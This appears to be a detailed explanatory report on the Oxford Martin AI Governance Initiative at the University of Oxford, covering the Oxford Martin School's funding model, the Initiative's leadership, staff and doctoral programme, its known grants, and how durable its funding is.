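# The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative: organisation, funding and place in the University of Oxford

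## What is the Oxford Martin School, and how does it fund research programmes?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative, or AIGI) is a research group at the University of Oxford that studies how governments, companies and international bodies can manage the risks of artificial intelligence. It is part of the Oxford Martin School, a research department of the University that pays teams of Oxford academics to work together on one problem, usually for a few years. The School calls each team a programme, and the Initiative is one of them.

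The School announced the Initiative on 4 September 2023, along with two other programmes, in *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero, AI and critical metals*. The Initiative's task was to anticipate the risks of AI and help decision-makers develop national and international regulation. The Programme on Climate Policy works on the rules that determine how countries meet the goals of the Paris Agreement, and the Programme on Rethinking Natural Resources studies whether engineers could recover metals dissolved in volcanic plumes. In 2024 the School added another AI programme, on detecting attacks on AI systems, which it introduced in *New programmes focus on AI threats, 'second-life' EV batteries and digital pandemic tools*.

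Oxford has no single chain of command, which makes the School's place in it hard for outsiders to understand. The University's departments and faculties employ most of the researchers and hold their grants, and they belong to four academic divisions (Humanities; Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences; Medical Sciences; Social Sciences). The more than thirty colleges are self-governing, with their own property, income and fellows. They admit undergraduates and teach them in small groups. Professors commonly hold both a department post and a college fellowship. The School is a department in the Social Sciences Division. Unusually, its research teams work in offices and laboratories all over the University. "It's a virtual school in a way," an Oxford press officer told Physics Today in *Oxford tackles the future* (2005). Since 2013 the School has had its own building in central Oxford, with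 a lecture theatre and seminar rooms that the teams share.

### James Martin's gift

The Oxford Martin School's first funding came from James Martin (1933–2013), who studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and became known for writing and advising on computing. He thought university researchers had become too specialised to deal with large problems. In June 2005 he gave Oxford the money for an interdisciplinary school, which opened as the James Martin 21st Century School.

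Accounts of how much Martin gave differ, mostly because they count different things. The founding gift was $100 million, which the Oxford Martin School describes as an endowment, meaning capital that a university invests to spend the returns. Physics Today valued this gift at £60 million, while Philanthropy Impact, in *Oxford University matched funding appeal raises $100m in a year*, valued it at £66 million at the 2010 exchange rate. His second gift to the School, a 2009 pledge of up to $50 million, was worth about £33 million. Together the two gifts come to up to $150 million, or about £93 million to £99 million.

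After Martin's death, the student newspaper Cherwell reported that his donations to Oxford "greatly exceed" £100 million. That total presumably includes gifts other than the School's endowment and the 2009 pledge. Times Higher Education reported one such gift, a promise of £670,000 a year for an Institute for Science and Civilisation, which later became one of the School's institutes under another name.

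The School's pages *Dr James Martin* and *About Us* still describe its founder's gift as the largest in Oxford's history, which was true in 2005 but no longer is. The wealth magazine Spear's put Martin's gift at 62 million, below the 75 million that the investor Michael Moritz gave the University some years later. In 2019 the American financier Stephen Schwarzman gave £150 million for a humanities centre, more than twice Martin's 2005 gift in cash terms and still well above it after inflation. *The Oxford Martin School* (2019), by Ella Adlen, then the School's research and programmes manager, more accurately calls Martin's donation the largest "at the time".

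### The matched funding scheme of 2009–10

In March 2009, during the financial crisis, Martin offered the School up to $50 million more if other donors gave the same amount within a year. Cherwell reported that any donation to Oxford would count, but the School says the offer covered only donations to new research projects that would join it.

Oxford academics and prospective donors proposed projects for matched funding. The School received more than 35 applications and selected the 19 that best met its criteria. Thirty donors together paid half the cost of these projects and Martin paid the other half, for a total of $100 million. The donors were individual philanthropists, charities, companies and research bodies, and included George Soros and Adrian Beecroft, a former chief investment officer at the private equity firm Apax Partners.

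On average, each of the 19 projects had a little over $5 million in funding, several times what a programme gets from the School today. The James Martin 21st Century School's newsletter *Introducing the new size and shape of the James Martin 21st Century School* (2010) lists fifteen new programmes and institutes. The other four awards went to new projects within the School's existing institutes, such as those on migration and ageing. The University of Oxford's podcast page for the School is less exact and counts all 19 as new programmes. The School took its present name in the autumn of 2010.

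Matching gave outside donors a good deal of influence over what the School studied. The School chose between the applications, but the scheme could fund only subjects for which donors would pay half.

### From a two-page idea to an award

Most programmes now start with the School's annual open competition. Adlen describes the approach as bottom-up because the School does "not create" its programmes and waits for Oxford's academics to propose them. For years the School set a broad theme for each round, such as "Global Commons" or "Great Transitions", but recent rounds have had none.

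*Opportunities for research funding*, the School's call for its 2026 round, lists four criteria. The problem must be of global significance (scale), the research must be of the highest international standard (excellence), and the work must have a believable route to effects outside academia (impact). Applicants must also explain why the School, rather than another funder, should pay for the work (additionality). The School wants "high-risk high-reward" ideas that a research council would be unlikely to support.

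The School selects programmes in two stages. Applicants first send an expression of interest of no more than two pages, with a rough budget. The School's Management Committee reads these and asks a few teams for full proposals. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Oxford Martin School* page, expressions of interest for the current round are due by 27 January 2027 and full proposals in mid-May, and the School hopes to decide by the end of June so that teams can start in the autumn.

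The committee consists almost entirely of senior University officers. When the School published its ten-year report, *Ideas into Action*, the members were the heads of the four divisions, a second representative of the chair's division, the pro-vice-chancellor for research and the School's director. No outside donors were members. The School also has an advisory council of business people, politicians and scientists. According to the report, the council gives advice and support, and the committee has executive responsibility for strategy and research funding.

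Most applicants fail at the first stage. In 2025 the School picked four programmes from more than 60 ideas, according to its October announcement, *Oxford Martin School launches four new programmes to address global challenges*. For an earlier round, TORCH, Oxford's humanities research centre, told applicants in *A Call for Expressions of Interest* (2018) to expect about eight full proposals and three or four awards, so a team that reached the second stage had roughly an even chance.

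Awards for 2026 and 2027 run for two to five years and are worth between £250,000 and £1 million. The School's *Research funding* (2024), the call for the 2025 round, mentioned past programmes of one to five years with budgets from £100,000. In practice, awards seem to be close to the maximum. In October 2026 the Oxford Martin School gave around £1 million each to four programmes, on electrification, geological hydrogen, antifungals and the ageing of the immune system. Inflation has reduced the real value of that maximum, since the School's *A novel recipe for intellectual innovation* reported in 2012 that six programmes shared £6.4 million, an average of just over £1 million each.

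A million pounds over five years is £200,000 a year, which pays for a small team and some of its directors' time. The directors are academics with posts elsewhere in Oxford, and the School expects to cover part of their salaries. In the 2025 round, it considered a fifth of the lead director's time ideal. The 2026 terms set a range of 5 to 20 per cent of each applicant's time and require at least two applicants, from different departments. Adlen says that interdisciplinary work often needs a programme manager, a post that other funders tend to cut first when they reduce a budget. The School also helps teams with fundraising and communications. It does not pay for research outside the University.

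The amount teams must raise themselves has varied. In an earlier call circulated by TORCH, the School described its competition as "primarily a partnership scheme", offered up to £1 million, and gave preference to teams that could secure matching funds. In its calls for 2025 and 2026, the School states no such preference. It instead asks how the project would continue after the School's funding ends, so teams still have to raise money, but later.

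The School also sets up programmes outside the annual round. In the 2025–26 academic year it opened a competition for a single £1 million programme on the impact of generative AI. According to the Faculty of Law's notice *Oxford Martin School funding call*, the School and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would each pay half, and the winners would also get credits for using OpenAI's models and money for computing. The School and OpenAI chose the subject before any academic applied, which was quite different from the bottom-up method that Adlen described. None of the four programmes that the School announced in October 2026 is on generative AI.

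### When an award ends

Ian Goldin, the School's first director, described it in *Ideas into Action* as a "kickstarter" for experimental research. The School funds teams at the start, when they have no track record to show other funders, and expects them to find support elsewhere later. According to Goldin, many of the early programmes had "matured into independently funded institutes" within a decade, which freed the School to back new ones.

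According to the funding dates in the same report, the School had stopped funding fifteen programmes by 2015. It had funded them for between three and seven years, with a median of five. One of the two funded for seven years was the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival and received School funding from 2005 to 2012.

The Oxford Martin School website now lists more than fifty names under "Former Programmes". Some are projects that finished. Others are institutes that continued without the School, such as the Environmental Change Institute, which is still part of Oxford's geography department. A few carry the name of an outside partner, such as the Rockefeller Foundation Economic Council on Planetary Health. A group on the list has left the School's portfolio, but its work may have continued.

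Not every programme leaves after five years. The Oxford Institute of Population Ageing had School funding from 2005, and the ten-year report gives no end date. The School's *Programmes* page has listed the Institute beside the Initiative, which began in 2023. A group can evidently stay in the School for much longer than one award lasts, though the page does not show who pays for the Institute.

The School's figures for how much outside money its programmes attract deserve some caution. *Ideas into Action* reports that the School "raised and invested" £50 million between 2005 and 2015, that this helped researchers obtain "a further £184m", and that the leverage rate was 268 per cent. But a further £184 million would be 368 per cent of the School's £50 million. The 268 per cent rate is correct only if the £184 million includes the School's £50 million, which would make the outside money £134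 million. Goldin's remark that other funders had "more than tripled" the available resources fits this lower figure better. Four years later, Adlen put the School's own spending at over £70 million and believed that it had leveraged "over £100m". On any of these figures, outside funders contributed more than the School did. But these are totals, and a few very successful institutes could account for most of the money.

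### How the Initiative joined the School

There is no public record of how the School chose the Initiative. The September 2023 launch notice describes the three new programmes but does not mention a competition, an application or the size of any award.

The timing fits an open call. In October 2022 the School invited proposals in *Funding applications open for innovations to overcome major contemporary challenges*, with a deadline of 30 January 2023, and programmes from its annual rounds usually begin in the autumn. The theme was innovation and the barriers to it, which the School said included "legal or governance constraints". A group working on AI regulation could have applied under that heading, as could the climate policy and metals programmes that started at the same time. But the School has made separate arrangements with partners before and since, and announcing the three programmes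 together does not prove that they were all selected the same way.

The 2022 call offered £100,000 to £1 million over one to five years. If the Initiative was selected through that call, the School's original award was at most £1 million and should run out by about autumn 2028. Otherwise, those limits may not apply.

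## Who runs the Initiative, and how is it tied to Oxford's departments and colleges?

Two academics from different Oxford departments direct the Initiative. Robert Trager is a political scientist who studies diplomacy and international agreements. Maike Osborne is a professor of machine learning, the branch of computing in which systems learn from data. Their fields match the Initiative's description of itself in *About* as one of the few centres in the world to study AI governance "from both technical and policy perspectives".

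### The two directors

Trager is a Senior Research Fellow at the Blavatnik School of Government, the University's public policy department. According to the Initiative's profile *Robert Trager*, he was previously Professor of Political Science at the University of California, Los Angeles, and had also taught at Yale. He has published on technology races between countries and on certifying whether a country regulates civilian AI properly. He also leads the international work of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a separate research organisation. Trager handles much of the Initiative's contact with governments. In its *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024), the Initiative counted nearly 100 talks he had given that year, and he organised and moderated a day on AI governance at a United Nations summit in Geneva.

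Osborne works in the Department of Engineering Science, where she designs algorithms that reason about uncertain data. Astronomers have used them to find distant planets, and engineers have used them to help self-driving cars detect when roadworks have made their maps out of date. Outside her field she is better known for a 2013 paper with the economist Carl Frey. According to Exeter College's *Professor Maike Osborne*, the paper estimated that 47 per cent of US jobs were at risk of automation. That work brought her to the School long before the Initiative existed. According to the Initiative's profile *Maike Osborne*, she joined in January 2015 as lead researcher of the Oxford Martin Programme on Technology and Employment.

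She also directs the University's doctoral training centre in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS), which trains some of the Initiative's students, according to *Maike Osborne*, a profile from ELLIS Oxford, the Oxford unit of a European machine-learning network.

The two directors have the same title, but Trager seems to do more of the day-to-day running. The programme manager reports to him alone. The Initiative called him "our Director" in its 2024 and 2025 newsletters, and the Oxford Martin School has called him "programme director" in its news. There is no public account of how he and Osborne divide decisions.

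### The programme manager

The School's 2023 *Job Description* for the Initiative's programme manager is the clearest evidence of how the Initiative works from day to day. The post was full-time for three years, with a salary of £36,024 to £44,263. The manager reported to Trager for the Initiative's work and had a "professional reporting line" to the School's head of administration and finance. Presumably Trager would decide what needed doing, and the School would make sure the manager followed University rules.

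The manager was responsible for all the Initiative's daily operations. These included recruitment, purchasing, visitors, events, the website, the newsletter and keeping researchers on different projects in touch with each other. The manager had to keep research within an agreed budget and know the University's financial procedures thoroughly.

Fundraising was part of the manager's job from the beginning. The School wanted someone to look for funding opportunities (such as governments' requests for research proposals), help write applications and deal with funders. The manager would do this with the University's Research Services, which handles research grants and contracts, and its Development Office, which raises donations.

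The manager also had to work closely with senior administrative and finance staff in "key partner Departments and Schools". The School named the Blavatnik School of Government, the Department of Engineering Science, and the Department of Politics and International Relations. The first two are the directors' departments. The School did not name the Department of Computer Science, which has since become one of the two departments through which the Initiative's technical students enter Oxford.

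Nikki Sun is now the Initiative's research and programme manager. Its technical programme has its own manager, Sami Wymes, who has an Engineering Science email address.

### Staff

In April 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative listed ten staff on its website, including the two directors and Sun. Two others lead research areas. Fazl Barez leads technical AI governance, meaning technical work that helps people oversee AI, such as ways to evaluate models or check compliance with rules. The School has also called him the Initiative's technical director. Marta Ziosi leads work on best practices for AI developers, including risk management and technical standards. She was previously a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, according to her Initiative profile.

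The remaining five are the philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher; the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo; and three postdoctoral researchers, Isaac Friend, Ben Garfinkel and Rivka Mitchell. The Initiative also recruits people trained outside policy. Its early advertisement, which the funding directory Fundit reposted as *Postdoctoral Researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative*, invited applications from people with doctorates in political science, computer science, engineering, law or policy. Mitchell's doctorate was on random graphs, and Friend's was on cause and effect in quantum networks.

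The staff has probably grown since April, because the University advertised six research posts during 2026. The posts in *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Risk* (2026) and *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Geopolitics* (2026) were for two years each, and *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Law* (2026) was also fixed-term. The School's *Vacancies* page then advertised two more two-year posts, with a deadline of 9 November, on a grant-funded project about AI verification. The researchers will study how the parties to an international agreement could check that AI data centres obey agreed rules on computing, without exposing private information.

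The sixth post is in the Department of Engineering Science, not at the School. The University advertised it in *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026), seeking someone to work on how to tell whether AI systems that keep learning remain safe by examining their internal workings. The Initiative pays for the post, which lasts one year and may be extended for a second.

### Affiliates, fellows and advisers

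The April 2026 list included 51 people besides the staff. Of these, 25 were research affiliates, 14 were DPhil affiliates (DPhil is Oxford's name for a PhD), three were faculty affiliates, and nine were visiting fellows or senior advisers.

The Initiative does not appear to have published a definition of an affiliate, but it seems to use the word for someone who contributes to its research or takes part in its community without being on its staff. Many affiliates have a main job or a course of study elsewhere. The Initiative's profile *Lisa Soder*, for example, lists her as a policy officer at the European AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Another research affiliate was studying for a master's degree at the Blavatnik School, according to *Orsolya Dobe*. The title of affiliate therefore does not show that the Initiative pays someone or that the person speaks for it.

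Some affiliates nevertheless do much of the work. In its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025), the Initiative announced that Andrew Sutton, a former banker and new affiliate, would lead its research on AI and the financial system. Another research affiliate, Matthew Sharp, led a paper on unequal access to AI agents, and the DPhil affiliate Ben Harack led a long report on verifying international agreements. Counting only the ten staff leaves these people out, but it is much less misleading than counting all 61 names as the Initiative's workforce, because outsiders cannot tell how much time most affiliates give.

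The categories are also rather loose. Janvi Ahuja and Luise Eder were both doctoral students at Oxford when they joined in 2025, but the Initiative lists Ahuja as a research affiliate and Eder as a DPhil affiliate. A "faculty affiliate" is not always a member of Oxford's faculty, since Tim Rudner, who has that title, is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto.

Visiting fellows come through a scheme that the School runs. In 2024 they included Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, two assistant professors from American universities and Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the UK prime minister. The Initiative also uses "fellows" for participants in its training course for social scientists, who do not join the staff by taking it. In its 2026 *Call for Applications*, it offered 15 to 20 of these fellows monthly online sessions and a conference in Oxford in October.

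### The Technical AI Governance programme

The Initiative's closest tie to a department is the Technical AI Governance programme (TAIG), which it hosts jointly with the Department of Engineering Science. TAIG supports doctoral students in engineering and computer science. According to its *AIGI Spring Newsletter* (2025), the Initiative launched the programme in March 2025. TAIG's academic members include Philip Torr, a professor of engineering science, and Alessandro Abate, a professor of verification and control.

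According to the Initiative's *How to Apply?*, students apply for a doctorate to Engineering Science or Computer Science, not to the Initiative. They apply in the same way as other doctoral applicants, then email TAIG's manager so that a programme panel will look at their application. An applicant therefore needs both a place from the University and a studentship from TAIG. For entry in 2026, the main deadline was 2 December 2025, and the departments could also consider applicants who met it for departmental funding. TAIG would consider applications until 3 March 2026 if it still had studentships to award.

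There are two routes, which the Initiative describes in *Studentship Structure*:

- On the direct route, applicants propose a project in technical AI governance to one of the two departments. Those who succeed get a technical and a policy supervisor. Coursework is optional.
- On the other route, applicants go through AIMS, the training centre that Osborne directs, and spend a year on advanced technical courses. The Initiative then matches them to governance projects and provides co-supervision.

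Each student has one technical supervisor from Engineering Science or Computer Science and another who works on governance, policy or law. The Initiative's *Why TAIG?* says that Barez, the postdoctoral researchers and the faculty affiliates also advise students and try to keep projects close to the Initiative's list of priorities. The list includes the governance of computing infrastructure, audits that protect private data, and technical standards. Students can use the departments' laboratories and computing clusters, and each has a computing budget.

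The Initiative relies on the departments to award degrees and provide much of its equipment. In return, the departments get funded students and a supervisor from another field. The Initiative also has some influence over what doctoral students in other departments study, because the panel that awards studentships can favour projects that match the Initiative's priorities.

In December 2024 the Initiative expected to fund seven DPhils a year from autumn 2025. Seven students joined that year: Mauricio Baker, Michael Chen, Sergey Ichtchenko, Lucas Irwin, Avi Semler, Chandler Smith and Evžen Wybitul. An outside grant pays for the programme. In January 2026 Oxford's Mathematical Institute also advertised the studentships. This suggests that TAIG was looking for mathematicians too, although their degrees would still be in engineering or computer science.

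### The shared studentship and the laboratory

AIMS and the Initiative also advertised a joint studentship for October 2026. According to AIMS's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship*, it covers course fees and living costs for four years, and Osborne and Trager are the supervisors. The project is on technical AI governance and safety. Possible topics include verifying how a company trained a model and letting outsiders audit an AI system without seeing private data.

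AIMS is a Centre for Doctoral Training, a programme that admits students as a group and teaches them together before they specialise. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK public funder, supports these centres. Osborne's two directorships must make it easier to arrange a joint studentship, but they also make the link between AIMS and the Initiative depend a good deal on one person.

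Teaching also connects the two organisations. Ben Bucknall, a DPhil affiliate who began his doctorate before the 2025 group, was due to teach AIMS students a course on AI governance in 2026. Barez had already taught the Initiative's first course, "AI Safety and Alignment", in Engineering Science, and it drew more students than expected.

Barez also leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab (TSG Lab). The School's profile *Dr Fazl Barez* describes it as the Initiative's lab, while Engineering Science's profile *Fazl Barez* lists it as part of Information Engineering and does not mention the Initiative. The lab gives Engineering Science as its address. Its principal investigators, the academics responsible for its research, are Barez and Trager. Its members include Bucknall, Irwin and Friend, who is one of the Initiative's postdoctoral researchers.

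The two descriptions are compatible if the lab is a research group in the department that also does much of the Initiative's technical work. But they make it hard to tell which people and work belong to the Initiative. Some of the lab's students and assistants are not on the Initiative's April list. On its *Vacancies* page, the lab calls TAIG "Oxford's dedicated funding vehicle" for research on technical AI safety and governance, and encourages people applying to the lab to seek TAIG funding. The page also advertised the Initiative's post in AI and risk, which was based at the School.

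The Oxford Martin School named two other partner departments in 2023, the Blavatnik School and Politics and International Relations, but the Initiative has no visible equivalent of TAIG with either. Its main tie to the Blavatnik School is Trager's post. Any ties to Politics and International Relations have not produced a jointly hosted programme.

### The colleges

No college appears to have a formal agreement with the Initiative. Its ties to colleges run through individual people.

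Osborne has the clearest college connection. She is an Official Fellow of Exeter College, according to the University's departmental profile, *Maike Osborne*. St Peter's College lists her as a non-stipendiary (unsalaried) lecturer in engineering science in *Professor Maike Osborne*. Exeter's profile mentions her work with the School on technology and employment but not the Initiative, so there is no sign that either college helps run it.

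Neither Trager's profile nor Barez's two profiles mention a fellowship at an Oxford college. Trager's title, Senior Research Fellow of the Blavatnik School, refers to a research post in a University department and does not make him a fellow of a college.

Every doctoral (DPhil) student at Oxford belongs to a college or similar hall as well as a department. The department handles research and supervision, while the college offers a community, welfare support and often housing. TAIG does not direct its students to any particular college, so the seven who joined in 2025 could all be at different colleges.

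## Who pays for the Initiative, and what does the money buy?

Three grants to the Initiative, or for research there, are on public record, totalling about $5.8 million. One grant, for the TAIG programme, makes up 94 per cent of that. It is listed in *University of Oxford* (2025), a notice from the American foundation Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a smaller sum for the Initiative from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that recommended the TAIG grant, also recommended $35,000 to an American charity for research at the Initiative.

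A restricted grant is money that the recipient may spend only on a stated purpose. With general support, the recipient decides.

| Donor | Date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose | Restricted or general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | March 2025 | £4,251,555 (about $5.4 million) over four years | University of Oxford | Creating the TAIG programme | Restricted |
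| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $311,000 (recommended) | University of Oxford Development Trust Fund | Support for the Initiative | General |
| Open Philanthropy (recommended) | Undated, probably late 2024 or early 2025 | $35,000 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Research activities at the Initiative | Restricted, but broadly |

### The grant for technical AI governance

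Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Open Philanthropy's staff found and recommended grants, which Good Ventures usually funded. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

The TAIG grant averages about £1.06 million a year, slightly more than the maximum the School now offers a programme for its entire term. It was the largest of twelve grants to the University that Open Philanthropy listed in late 2025, ahead of two for malaria vaccines. Three of the others were for work on AI, including $622,167 to replicate research on language models, but the Initiative is not named in any of them.

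According to Good Ventures, the money supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty who want to do technical analysis that helps people govern AI. There is no published breakdown of how the money is divided between the three groups. Seven students joined in 2025.

A rough calculation suggests that the students could use up much of the grant. If seven joined every autumn and each stayed for four years, as on the joint studentship with AIMS, the programme would have seven students in its first year, then 14, 21 and 28. That adds up to 70 years of study over the four years of the grant. If the whole grant went on students, there would be about £61,000 for each year of study. A British student's fees and living allowance cost roughly half of that, but an overseas student's cost most of it, because overseas fees are several times higher. So the number of researchers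 the grant can also support depends a good deal on where the students come from. On its vacancies page, the TSG Lab particularly encourages overseas applicants who are worried about fees to look into TAIG funding.

The Initiative pays for a senior research post in Engineering Science, which the University of Oxford advertised at £49,119 to £58,265 a year. The money probably comes from the TAIG grant, because that grant covers postdoctoral work of this kind.

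Good Ventures dates the grant to March 2025, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in its December 2024 newsletter that it expected to fund seven DPhils a year. Perhaps it already knew that the grant was likely. In the same newsletter, it complained that governments, industry and philanthropic organisations "appear to be under-investing" in training and research on technical AI governance, and promised to expand its own programme.

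### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund arrives at a sum

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises rounds in which outside evaluators, called recommenders, advise wealthy donors on what to support. Tallinn was the only donor in the 2025 round. Twelve recommenders took part: six on a main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track. In its guidance for the 2026 round, the fund says the fairness track is about using AI "to empower the disempowered" and the freedom track is about avoiding concentrations of authority. Recommenders on any track could support any eligible applicant.

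The fund calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Each recommender estimates how much good extra money would do for each applicant at different levels of funding, which economists call a marginal utility function. Unlike members of an ordinary grants committee, recommenders don't vote on a sum. The estimated benefit of extra money usually falls as funding rises, because an organisation spends its first money on whatever it needs most.

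Suppose a recommender has $200,000 to split between a think tank and a university lab. The recommender believes that each dollar would do 10 units of good at the think tank for the first $100,000 and 4 units after that, and that each dollar would do 6 units at the lab. The best use of the money is to give each $100,000, even though the recommender thinks the think tank's most urgent work is better than anything at the lab.

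Tallinn similarly states how much he values letting each recommender direct more of his money, and adjusts this as the round goes on. The fund's software combines his estimates with theirs and simulates many ways of dividing the money. It also creates an artificial thirteenth recommender, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", by averaging the twelve people's estimates with equal weight. An organisation's total is the sum of what the three tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender would give it. In 2025 Tallinn could also make some final changes.

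For the Initiative, the Survival and Flourishing Fund published these figures:

| Source of the recommendation | For the Initiative | For all organisations | Initiative's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | $0 | $14.97 million | 0% |
| Freedom track | $12,000 | $13.99 million | 0.1% |
| Fairness track | $154,000 | $1.80 million | 8.6% |
| Average recommender | $144,000 | $3.58 million | 4.0% |
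| Total | $311,000 | $34.33 million | 0.9% |

The four sums for the Initiative add up to $310,000 because the fund rounds them separately.

About half of the sum recommended for the Initiative therefore came from three people with a small share of the money. They may have valued its work on unequal access to AI, but the fund did not publish reasons for individual sums. The main track's $0 means only that its six recommenders saw better uses for the money they had; they may still have valued the Initiative's work. A few very high estimates can pull up an average, so the $144,000 does not show that most recommenders were keen. The fund says that it designed the process to favour organisations that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone likes.

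The Initiative was to receive $30,000 of the $311,000 early, as a "speculation grant", an advance that people chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers can approve before the main evaluation. According to the announcement's footnotes, the fund deducts an advance from the final sum if the advance is smaller, so the Initiative was due another $281,000. An applicant normally needs an advance to be sure of consideration, and more than 95 per cent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one, so it is not a sign of special favour.

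The fund lists the $311,000 as "recommended" in its table of grants because some recommendations may never become grants, if Tallinn finds them too difficult or time-consuming to arrange. There is no public confirmation that Oxford received the full sum. But the fund had paid out almost all of the round's advances when it published its announcement, so the Initiative very probably has at least the $30,000 advance.

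Unlike many others in the round, the Initiative could claim its grant without raising money elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a separate organisation where Trager leads the international work, was recommended $756,000 but could get $696,000 of it only by attracting other donors. The Centre's grant is not part of the Initiative's total.

Tallinn's recommenders would have given the Initiative more if they had had more to distribute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists, for other donors, what each organisation would have received from a larger round. The University of Oxford Development Trust Fund would have received $60,000 more if the round had been $5 million larger, or $210,000 more if $15 million larger. This money would almost certainly have been for the Initiative, since no other recommendation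 in the 2025 round went to that trust fund. It is not clear whether any donor took up the suggestion.

The 2025 recommendation seems to be the only one the Survival and Flourishing Fund has made for the Initiative so far. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes nothing for the Initiative, though it includes $280,000 for a similar programme at Cambridge. The fund planned to announce the main results of its 2026 round in September but does not appear to have published them yet.

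### The grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

Open Philanthropy recommended the $35,000 grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an American charity that helps university research groups working on threats to humanity's survival. Because Oxford was not the recipient, the grant does not appear in the list of Open Philanthropy's grants to the University.

Open Philanthropy's description has no date, but the grant may be from late 2024 or early 2025. It is listed beside several other grants, one of which followed an award made in February 2024. For two of them, Open Philanthropy used exchange rates of about $1.26 to the pound and $1.05 to the euro, which match those of late 2024 and early 2025. This date is only a guess, because grants listed together may be from different months.

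Open Philanthropy did not explain why it used an intermediary. The TAIG grant shows that it had no general difficulty giving money to Oxford. The most likely reason is convenience, since BERI can hire a contractor, book travel or buy equipment for researchers without going through a university's purchasing and hiring procedures, which can take months. For a few small expenses, that delay may matter more than the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also sent $719,000 through BERI in 2025 for the Oxford China Policy Lab.

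Money that goes through an intermediary such as BERI is harder to trace, because BERI might spend it on the Initiative's behalf without Oxford receiving it. Even complete University accounts could then leave it out.

### Posts and projects with no named funder

The Initiative's job advertisements suggest that it has other sources of money. In autumn 2024 it sought someone for a two-year project called Workload Classification and Verification for AI Governance, at £38,674 to £46,913 a year. The advertisement, *Postdoctoral Researcher*, describes the project as using computing hardware to monitor its own use while protecting users' privacy, but does not name a funder.

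The TAIG grant is not an obvious source of funding for the post, since applications for the post closed in November 2024, four months before the date of the grant. Another possible source was a special round, funded by Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson, on hardware that can prove whether AI developers are keeping to an agreement. The subject is very close to the Oxford project, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists no grant to Oxford. The School's own award, or a donor who has not announced it, could have paid for the post.

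The Oxford Martin School advertised two AI verification posts in autumn 2026. It calls the project "grant-funded" but does not name the donor. The salaries are £40,178 to £48,700 for a researcher and £50,067 to £59,396 for a senior researcher. Over two years they total about £180,000 to £216,000, before pensions and other employer's costs. Both researchers will supervise research assistants, so the full cost is probably well over £200,000. The TAIG grant could cover this, since it supports technical postdoctoral research, but the School's wording sounds more like a separate grant for one project. If so, that grant is probably about as large as Tallinn's.

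A technical post fits the TAIG grant better. Two months after the award, the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Researcher* (2025) advertised a two-year post researching cause and effect in AI systems, including how to argue that a system is safe. The post was at the School, and the University again did not say who would pay for it.

It is less clear which grant pays for the Initiative's posts in law, risk and geopolitics. The University of Oxford advertised all three in spring 2026, and none has much to do with the technical analysis that the TAIG grant is meant to support. Their salaries total between £197,000 and £260,000 over the contracts, depending on the grades of the people appointed. Tallinn's $311,000, worth about £240,000, could cover most or all of this, and it is the only known grant that the Initiative may spend as it likes. The School's award could be paying for the posts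 instead. The legal researcher's duties include helping to write funding proposals.

### The total and what it leaves out

The three documented grants add up to $5,769,018, or about £4.5 million. Open Philanthropy recommended about 95 per cent of this, and Tallinn's contribution makes up the rest. If Tallinn paid only the advance, the total is just under $5.5 million.

This total does not correspond to any one year's budget, because the TAIG grant covers four years and the other two have no published end date. It also leaves out money the Initiative must have received. By March 2025, the Initiative had been running for 18 months and had already hired a programme manager and at least one postdoctoral researcher. A $35,000 grant could not have paid for them. The School's award presumably paid for much of this early work, but the School has not published the amount.

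The joint studentship with AIMS may bring in some public money, because a UK research council supports AIMS. But AIMS does not say how much of the cost each side pays, so the Initiative could be paying all of it.

No other government grant to the Initiative is on record, nor is any company gift. This is weak evidence that there are none, because the Initiative does not appear to publish annual accounts or a full list of donors, and the verification posts show that it can have a grant without naming the funder in public. The School planned to share the cost of a generative AI programme with OpenAI, but that programme was separate from the Initiative.

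Even for the TAIG grant, Good Ventures has published the purpose and the total but not the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much the University keeps for overheads such as buildings and administration, when the money arrives, or whether later payments depend on results.

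## How durable and how independent is the arrangement?

The Initiative's two largest known sources of money could run out within a few months of each other. The School's award could end by about autumn 2028, if it came through the 2022 call, and the TAIG grant could end in about March 2029.

A student who starts a four-year studentship in autumn 2026 will finish in autumn 2030, more than a year after the grant period ends. The University may have set money aside for students who have already started, but the Initiative will need another large grant to keep admitting seven a year. Most of its newest research posts last two years or less, so staff could start to leave before the money runs out.

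A renewal is quite possible, since Open Philanthropy has made repeat grants to other Oxford institutes. Two of those institutes have closed anyway.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

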